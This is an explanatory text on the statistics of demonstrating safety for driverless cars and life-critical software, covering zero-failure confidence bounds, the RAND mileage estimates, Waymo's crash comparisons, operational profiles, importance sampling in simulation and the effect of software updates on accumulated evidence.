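Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aeroplane. The aeroplane type in the earlier example flies 60 million hours in its whole life. If a catastrophic condition never occurs in that time, the upper bound on its rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit, so even the type's complete operating record cannot demonstrate that it meets the limit.

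A lower confidence level helps only a little. The required distance is 0.7/p at 50% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, or 63 million and 419 million miles for the road death rate. The calculation also assumes a constant probability and independent miles, which is doubtful for a fleet whose roads and software change.

### The RAND estimates for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They calculated the mileage required for three tasks of increasing difficulty, using the US rates for 2013 as benchmarks.

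| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate near the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the benchmark, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

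A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and they would have to do so without a single death.

Estimating a rate precisely takes much longer because enough deaths have to occur to narrow the margin of error. At 95% confidence, the relative margin of error for a count of x deaths is roughly 1.96/√x. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the benchmark rate.

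Showing a modest improvement is harder still. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the benchmark. Over five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have only a 50% chance of passing a standard significance test at that distance. Raising the chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. If the fleet is only 5% better than human drivers, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

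Even these figures are optimistic, since they are based on the assumption that the human death rate is exactly known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per hundred million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Commercial fleets have since driven hundreds of times as far, but a company cannot use miles driven in service to justify starting the service.

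### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation and software researchers had reached similar conclusions more than twenty years earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attributed software failures to unpredictable inputs, since a program does not wear out. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure and the software receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

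1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A flight-control computer might process ten inputs a second. For its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹, its probability of failure per input, p, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

One of two possible shortcuts that Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take around 340,000 years of testing, and nobody could check whether the trend continued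 that far.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in ten billion hours. Engineers can test each version for long enough to estimate its failure rate, so it seems they can multiply these rates to get a system failure rate too low to establish by testing.

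The weak point is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independent versions would produce. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, as in Butler and Finelli's example, a century of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

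Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another t hours comes out as

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a system has an even chance of failing in the next thousand. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run a billion. Strong prior evidence would shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from that evidence.

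They also showed that debugging has diminishing returns. After 6,380 hours of testing, a command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 hours. Reaching 1,054 hours took 74,364 hours of testing, about three times as much testing for each hour of mean time to failure. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, while the remaining bugs are harder to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

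Other authors have read this work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected that interpretation. They still held that some requirements could not be validated, but thought the limit depended on the system and on how much testing was feasible. Faster computers had moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible.

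One example is the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this takes three billion demands without a failure. If simulating each demand takes a second, one computer needs 95 years, but a thousand need 35 days. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted. If the program that checks the answers is based on the same misconception as the software under test, three billion passed tests prove very little.

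According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most demanding class of safety software, but acknowledges that it is difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

### Records that contain failures

Real fleets have crashes, so the bound has to allow for them. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the number in n miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λn. The probability of exactly k crashes is

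e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

The 95% upper bound after k crashes is μ/n, where μ is the Poisson mean at which k or fewer crashes would have a probability of 5%. With no crashes, the equation is e^(−μ) = 0.05, which gives μ = 3.00 and the rule of three again. With one crash, it becomes e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05, and μ rises to 4.74.

The table gives the distance that a fleet needs to show a fatal-crash rate of at most 1.10 per hundred million miles.

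| Fatal crashes | Upper bound on μ | Miles needed | Observed rate at that distance, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 272 million | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 431 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 572 million | 0.35 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 705 million | 0.43 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.54 billion | 0.65 |

If a fleet drives 272 million miles without a fatal crash and then has one on the next mile, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate rises from 1.10 to 1.74 per hundred million miles. The fleet must then drive another 159 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound back to 1.10, so one crash increases the required driving by more than half. The crash is far from proof that the cars are dangerous, because even a fleet whose true rate is half the target has a 78% chance of at least one fatal crash in its first 272 million miles.

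The last column shows why small improvements are hard to demonstrate. Even with ten fatal crashes, a fleet's observed rate must be about 40% below the target for the upper bound to meet the target.

### What 95% confidence asserts

As in the urn example, the 95% describes the procedure, not any particular bound. Kalra and Paddock explain that once the miles are complete, the bound is a fixed number that is either correct or incorrect, so statisticians then speak of confidence rather than probability.

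A fleet with a clean record can have much less than a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose that a thousand companies each drive 272 million miles. Ten have cars with a fatal-crash rate a tenth of the 1.10 benchmark, and the other 990 have cars very slightly worse than the benchmark. About 7 of the ten safer fleets and 49 of the others will finish without a fatal crash. All 56 companies can correctly report an upper bound of 1.10 at 95% confidence, but the bound is false for 49 of them, or almost nine in ten.

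About 95% of the thousand bounds are still true, as the procedure is designed to achieve, because the other 944 or so companies had at least one fatal crash and their higher bounds are all correct. The false bounds all come from companies with no fatal crashes, whose records are the ones that companies would advertise and regulators would rely on.

Calculating the probability that this particular fleet is safe requires a starting opinion about how common safe fleets are. The formula from Littlewood and Strigini corresponds to treating all possible failure rates as equally plausible at the start. Under that assumption, an observer who has seen n clean miles should be 95% sure that the rate is below 3/n, which is exactly the frequentist bound. This agreement depends on the starting assumption. In the invented industry, a regulator who knew how few excellent fleets there were would be only about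 13% sure.

The confidence level also depends on how the company decides when to stop. Suppose a company plans to stop at 272 million miles if it has had no fatal crashes, at 431 million if it has had only one, or at 572 million if it has had only two. Each stopping point gives a valid 95% bound if the company fixes that distance in advance. But if the fleet's true rate is exactly 1.10, its chance of passing at one of the three points is about 9.4%, nearly double the nominal 5%. A company that checks its record every month and publishes the first favourable bound can mislead people even if it reports every crash accurately. Statisticians can correct for repeated checks, but the correction requires a stricter criterion and more miles.

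### Outcomes frequent enough to compare

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has the largest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced the results on 24 September 2026 and called them "unequivocal".

The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, calculated from police reports and official mileage figures. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Analysts weight it towards the parts of each city where the driverless cars travel most. Location matters because human injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

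Waymo uses an exact Poisson method to calculate 95% intervals for its crash rates. Its published figures imply that its cars were in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 80 in which an airbag deployed, and 3 with a serious injury or a death. The intervals in the table come from applying the Poisson method to these counts and treating the human rates as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
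|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Human drivers would have had around 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance. Even for serious injuries, there were only 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. The company leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the true count could be higher. But even six such crashes would be a reduction of about 90%.

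The intervals account only for chance in the driverless cars' own crashes, and errors in the human benchmark could matter more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The right correction for these cities is uncertain, but with none, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. It therefore compares the fleet with existing traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car.

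The advantage also varies by type of crash. Driverless cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, against an expected 169. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but these numbers are too small to establish any difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by American insurers, found a similar pattern in about 50 million of the same company's driverless miles. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For crashes that a person would normally report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for the driverless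 cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Driverless companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to judge which of the 736 reported crashes met that standard, and only 22% did.

The estimated reduction in injuries has also been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, cites an 80% reduction from a comparison at 7.1 million miles. The current figure is 82%, based on nearly forty times as many miles.

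None of this applies to other companies. Calculating a crash rate, or a bound on it, requires mileage as well as a crash count. ConsumerAffairs explains that the IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It has driven almost exactly the distance that the zero-failure bound requires for the national death rate. If the record contained no fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.10 per hundred million miles.

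The driverless record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a driverless car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The driverless car may have done nothing wrong, but the crash counts if fault is ignored, as it is in the human statistics. Excluding it would require excluding blameless drivers from the human figures too.

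Since the category of serious injury or death includes every recorded fatal crash, the published figures imply no more than about three fatal crashes. One fatal crash in 271.3 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of 1.75 per hundred million miles, and three give 2.86. The record therefore does not show that the fleet's fatal-crash rate is below the national death rate of 1.10 per hundred million miles, or that it meets a limit of one. It also does not show that the rate exceeds either figure, since one to three crashes give an observed rate of 0.4 to 1.1.

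The national figure is also a poor benchmark for this fleet. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, according to Waymo, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The crashed-vehicle rate is the right comparison for a fleet that counts every crash its cars are in. Using the crash rate instead makes driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

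The 95% reduction in serious crashes can stand in for the missing evidence on deaths only if a serious crash is about as likely to be fatal with a driverless car involved as without one. That is plausible, since the cars keep to speed limits and alcohol cannot impair their software. But the few crashes that remain might be unusually severe, and three cases are far too few to tell. Waymo combines serious injuries with deaths partly because a technology could in principle prevent serious injuries while still causing deaths.

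If the cars are much safer than the benchmark, more driving could show it fairly soon. If the fleet's true fatal-crash rate is a fifth of the 1.10 benchmark, it would have about an 87% chance of no more than two fatal crashes in 572 million miles, which is enough to put the upper bound at the benchmark. The fleet drove about 52 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco alone in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that distance within about three years. If its true rate is only 20% below the benchmark, it will need the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, which would take about a century at the same pace.

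## Which journeys and which software version the rate describes

The mileage calculations so far assume every mile is equally risky. A real record includes easy and hard miles, driven with old and new software, so the rate calculated from it may not apply to the next trip or to next year's fleet.

### One trip in many groups

Suppose the company's fleet has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and a passenger is about to cross a city on a rainy night in a car with the latest software. That trip belongs to every group in the table. The last column gives the zero-failure bound, which is three divided by the group's mileage.

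| Reference class | Miles without a fatal crash | 95% upper bound per mile |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 300 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Trips in this city | 60 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Trips with the current software | 25 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Night trips in rain | 6 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Night trips in rain, in this city, with the current software | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The bounds differ only because the groups contain different amounts of driving, not because anyone has found that rainy nights are more dangerous. But the groups' true frequencies probably differ too, and the passenger has to choose one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single trip belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and the definition of frequency does not determine which group to use.

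The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His advice doesn't settle the choice between night trips in rain and trips with the current software, because neither class contains the other. Their overlap is narrower than both but contains much less driving. The narrowest class contains only tonight's trip, so its frequency of fatal crashes will be zero or one.

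A regulator who licenses the whole fleet has an easier choice, since the licence covers a definite group of trips, those the fleet will make under it. But the record consists of trips the fleet has already made, so the regulator needs a reason to think the two groups are alike.

### Fixed faults and random encounters

A software fault is present on every trip. Suppose a car's software always mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge and drives into it. If the car meets an overturned lorry once in ten million miles, the fault adds 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile. In a windier region, where the car meets them twice as often, the fault adds 2 × 10⁻⁷, even though the software hasn't changed.

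Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, put this into a formula. Let x be a concrete scenario, specified down to the speeds, positions and weather. I(x) is one if the car fails in that scenario and zero if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario is

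θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

I(x) depends only on the car, so all the randomness comes from Op(x). Zhao and colleagues interpret θ as a limiting frequency in an infinite sequence of independently selected scenarios, so their interpretation has the difficulties of hypothetical frequentism.

The profile triggers some faults far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing hundreds of these faults would barely change the failure rate.

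Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that cars that rely on deep learning may behave differently when the same situation recurs. For such cars, I(x) becomes a probability between zero and one, but the average still depends on the profile.

### The same car on a different mix of roads

Engineers usually group scenarios into broad conditions. If a share wᵢ of the miles falls in condition i, where the failure rate is pᵢ, the overall rate is

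p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

Suppose a car's failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per mile on motorways and 10⁻⁶ in cities. If it drives 90% of its miles on motorways, its overall rate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. If it drives half its miles in cities, the same car's rate is 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, nearly five times as high.

Even with the 90/10 mix, about 92% of the failures happen in cities, so the overall rate depends heavily on the share of city driving and very little on how well the car drives on motorways.

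The overall rate can also rise while the car improves. If engineers halve both rates and the company then moves from the 90/10 mix to the 50/50 mix, the overall rate more than doubles, from 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For the same reason, the better of two companies' cars can have the higher overall rate.

### A bound for a mix that nobody tested

The zero-failure bound applies only if the tests contain the same mix of situations as actual use. The industrial standard IEC 61508 lists this among its assumptions for testing on-demand software, along with independent tests, a reliable way to detect failures, more than 100 tests, and no failures.

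Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what a tester can claim when the mix differs. They had in mind nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in several kinds of emergency. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, the protection software went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

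Suppose the software has passed all nᵢ tests in class i and has an unknown failure probability qᵢ there. The chance of such a clean record is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. Bishop and Povyakalo keep every combination of failure probabilities that gives the record a chance of at least 5%. Among these they look for the one with the highest overall failure probability when class i makes up a share pᵢ of actual use. The worst case generally puts all the failures into the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. The 95% upper bound is then approximately

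3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

A fleet with 27 million clean motorway miles and 3 million clean city miles has a bound of 10⁻⁷ per mile if it keeps that mix. If the mix changes to 50/50, the bound rises to 3 × 0.5/3,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile.

In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, software passes all 3,000 tests, which cover five classes of demand. Only six of the tests are in the rarest class, emergencies. If the mix of demands in use matches the mix in the tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 demands. If emergencies turn out to make up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 40.1 in 1,000. It rises this much because software that failed in 39% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%, or 40 in 1,000.

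The remedy requires relatively few extra tests. If any one class becomes ten percentage points more common, 300 extra tests in the rarest class keep the bound from rising above about 2.3 times its original value, and 300 extra tests in all five classes keep it from rising at all.

A company needs to drive more miles when it knows little about how its vehicles will be used. To show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per mile under any mix of motorway and city driving, it would need 300 million miles without a failure on motorways and another 300 million in cities.

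The method uses no prior opinion and makes no assumption about how failures in one class relate to failures in another. But it requires each class to mean the same thing in testing and in use. If the company tested in Phoenix but now does its city driving in San Francisco, the miles within the city class have changed and the bound no longer holds. The method also covers only failure-free records. In the nuclear setting, engineers who observe a failure correct the software and restart the tests from the beginning.

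### Separate rates for separate conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) criticises any assessment that pools all miles into one rate. Pooling implies that a mile on a quiet motorway is as informative as a mile in heavy city traffic, so a company can build up an impressive record on easy roads. The pooled rate also can't be applied to a new mix of roads, because nobody recorded how many miles were driven on each kind of road.

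Popov's alternative expresses degrees of belief about the accident rate in each road condition and the share of miles that each condition will make up, and it updates both with data from new driving. In an invented example, five identical cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The table shows the expected values before and after this driving, calculated from Popov's figures.

| Condition | Share of miles, before | Share of miles, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
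|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | | | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The expected rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises because the cars encountered the most dangerous condition more often than expected. Before the test, there was a 41% probability that the overall rate was at most 2 per 1,000 miles. After 500 clean miles, the pooled model raises this probability to 56%, while Popov's model lowers it to 36%.

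This result depends on treating the 500 miles as evidence about future use. If the company's engineers chose the test routes, the miles reflect only where they sent the cars. If the original shares are kept fixed, the same clean record lowers the expected overall rate to about 2.0. Popov's case for recording road conditions still holds, but an assessor has to decide whether test miles belong in the profile.

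The model also treats the rates in different conditions as independent, so a mile without an accident in rain is no evidence about the rate in sunshine. Popov concedes that this is a strong assumption, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The pooled model is at the opposite extreme and in effect counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition. The right degree of dependence is presumably somewhere in between, and Popov leaves open how to choose it.

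An average for the fleet may not describe any particular car. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes combining accident rates learned from the whole fleet with each car's own mix of roads. In the example above, one car drove 7 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition and another drove 45. If those mixes continue, the cars' expected rates are about 1.8 and 3.2 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though both cars are the same model with the same software. Popov could not test the proposal on real data because the US, British and German accident databases examined in the paper lacked the necessary detail.

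### Missing details in the record

Popov also compared the model with conservative Bayesian inference, a method that fixes only a few prior beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. After the 500 clean miles, this method gave a more optimistic result than the model with separate conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that the method is conservative only relative to the evidence and the statistical model the assessor gives it. They argue that if the method had included the road conditions, its conclusions would have been conservative in Popov's example too.

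One study concerns records that are accurate but incomplete. A safety monitor in a driverless car repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard, and a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. Each assessment in the study covers only a narrow reference class, for example one software version at junctions with traffic lights, in a city, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

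In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants to be 95% confident in a stated bound. Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. Suppose the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and the monitor then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second, would take about three years to make 10¹³ decisions.

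Better information can require more evidence because the least favourable prior belief can make one type of failure almost impossible in a good monitor. A single failure of that type then strongly suggests that the monitor is bad. If the assessor assumes no minimum probability for each type, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence. These results show how fragile a worst-case conclusion can be, but the targets are illustrative and do not translate into crashes per mile.

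Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if successive decisions are not independent. As the run of correct decisions grows, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without errors may only show that the car stayed in easy conditions for a long time.

### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most companies prefer to set up dangerous situations as tests rather than wait for them to arise. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide driving into types of situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and run selected cases of each type in a simulator, on a track or on the road.

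Zhao and colleagues compared scenario-based testing with mile-based testing, which uses whatever scenarios arise in ordinary driving. They considered a car with a single fault that engineers will fix if a test reveals it. If the fault causes failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios, mile-based testing misses it in t randomly selected scenarios with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If scenario-based testing runs tᵢ tests of each type i, and each reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the probability of missing the fault is the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all types.

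Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests, divided equally among 100 types of scenario, and the fault affects a tenth of cut-ins and nothing else. The ten cut-in tests miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If cut-ins make up one in a thousand ordinary scenarios, q is 10⁻⁴ and mile-based testing misses the fault about 90% of the time. If they make up a fifth, q is 0.02 and mile-based testing is almost certain to find it, while scenario-based testing still misses it 35% of the time.

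Neither approach is always better at finding faults, and which one is better depends on the operational profile. Estimating a failure rate from scenario tests also requires the profile. A company that has tested every type of scenario on its list still cannot calculate a crash rate unless it knows how common each type is and how often the car fails in it.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

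Ordinary random simulation is as slow as road testing when failures are rare. Importance sampling, which *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes, shortens the wait by generating dangerous situations more often and then giving each failure a smaller weight. If a scenario x has probability f(x) in the simulated traffic and the tester generates it with probability g(x), the estimated failure rate after N runs is

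(1/N) Σ I(xⱼ) f(xⱼ)/g(xⱼ).

Suppose that in the simulated traffic a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 100,000 miles, and that the car hits one in fifty of these pedestrians. The crash rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. A tester makes pedestrians step out once every ten miles, which is 10,000 times as often, and gives each crash a weight of 1/10,000 to compensate. In 100,000 simulated miles, about 10,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 200 of them, for a total weight of 0.02. Dividing this by the mileage gives the same rate, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion miles to produce 200 crashes.

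Liu and colleagues used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They built a traffic simulator from recordings of real driving and made dangerous behaviour by the other vehicles more frequent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes around 3,500 test episodes, which took about 936 hours on cloud servers. Ordinary simulation would have exposed a crash rate that high, so a method for rare events matters more for a car that is a thousand times safer.

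The weights correct only for the tester's own exaggeration. They recover the rate that ordinary simulation would have given, so the result is a frequency in the model. If real pedestrians step out three times as often as simulated ones, the true rate in the example is 6 × 10⁻⁷, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

An estimated accident probability can depend heavily on its inputs, as an aviation example shows. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, simulated an aeroplane flying between two peaks with a faulty altimeter. They gave the height error a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 feet and the pilot's reaction time an average of 30 seconds, and say they chose the distributions for illustration. Few engineers could tell from data whether the standard deviation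 should be 100 or 120 feet. If we assume more simply that the aeroplane hits the ground whenever it flies at least 600 feet too low, the probability is 10⁻⁹ with a standard deviation of 100 feet and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times as high, with 120 feet.

A bad choice of g can make the estimate less precise than ordinary simulation, as Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*. This can happen when the tester makes pedestrians more common but skidding lorries rarer than they are in the simulated traffic. The few lorry crashes that occur then carry very large weights.

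The choice of journeys and software version matters little to engineers who only want to find faults, because they can start fixing a failure without knowing its probability. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes simulated tests of a commercial self-driving lorry in which another vehicle cuts in while noise distorts the lorry's estimate of its position. The directed methods found failures where ordinary random simulation found none.

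### How closely a simulator matches the road

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is good enough for estimating risk. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate differs from the road estimate by less than a tolerance ε, with a probability above 1 − α. Their example uses near misses instead of crashes, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a required probability of 95%.

In the example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In simulation, 2,000 scenarios produce 45, a rate of 2.25%. The probability that the two estimates agree within the tolerance is about 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this probability to only 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes. A final run of 50,000 scenarios gives a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69%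 to 2.98%.

That narrow interval applies to the rate in the simulator. The tolerance was two percentage points either way, so the road rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5% without contradicting the test. The 83% is also approximate, because the calculation treats the observed difference as the true one and centres a normal curve on it.

The measure is weakest for the rarest events. If neither the road sample nor the simulation contains a fatal crash, the two estimates agree perfectly, so a simulator in which fatal crashes are impossible would pass. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and conclude that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physics and its development. They add that even close simulated and road estimates may come from very different failures. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) still lists imperfect simulators, and combining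 their results with track and road tests, among the unsolved problems.

### After a software update

A software update can change the scenarios in which a car fails. For example, engineers may fix a fault in how the car handles overturned lorries and introduce one in how it handles cyclists. The miles driven before the update are still an accurate record of how the old version performed, but the safety assessment is about the new one.

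Suppose the fleet's 300 million miles without a fatal crash came from twelve successive software versions, with 25 million miles each. Pooled, they support an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per mile. But suppose the first eleven versions had a fatal crash rate of zero and the current one has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, five times the company's limit. The current version would still have a 29% chance of completing its 25 million miles without a fatal crash, so the pooled record could be clean even though the software now in use exceeds the limit.

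Counting only the current version's miles avoids this problem but leaves far fewer miles to count. The large driverless fleet in Phoenix and San Francisco drove about 52 million miles in half a year. If a company of that size replaced its software every month and restarted the count each time, a month without a fatal crash would support an upper bound of about 35 fatal crashes per hundred million miles, more than thirty times the national death rate. Operating for more months would not lower that bound.

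The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Most engineers would not discard hundreds of millions of miles of data because of a corrected street name on the passenger's screen. But a new braking threshold may be a single number in the code, and retraining a neural network can alter its response to situations that nobody meant to change. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the period between significant updates, and an engineer must decide which updates are significant. Carrying over part of the old record requires a further judgement about how the versions are related, usually expressed as a prior belief.

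Replaying old recordings through the new software can give limited help. If the new version brakes where the old one did not, the driver behind would have reacted differently, so the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Engineers must then simulate the other driver, and the replayed miles depend on a model of human behaviour that may be wrong. An update may also change the operational profile. If it allows the cars onto motorways for the first time, the company has no earlier motorway miles to replay.

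## Combining earlier evidence with the operating record

A company that has just updated its software has few miles on the new version, but its engineers have analysed the design, tested the brakes and run the software through simulated traffic. The zero-failure bound leaves out this evidence, so it gives the same result for a carefully engineered car and a carelessly engineered one if both have driven the same number of miles without a failure.

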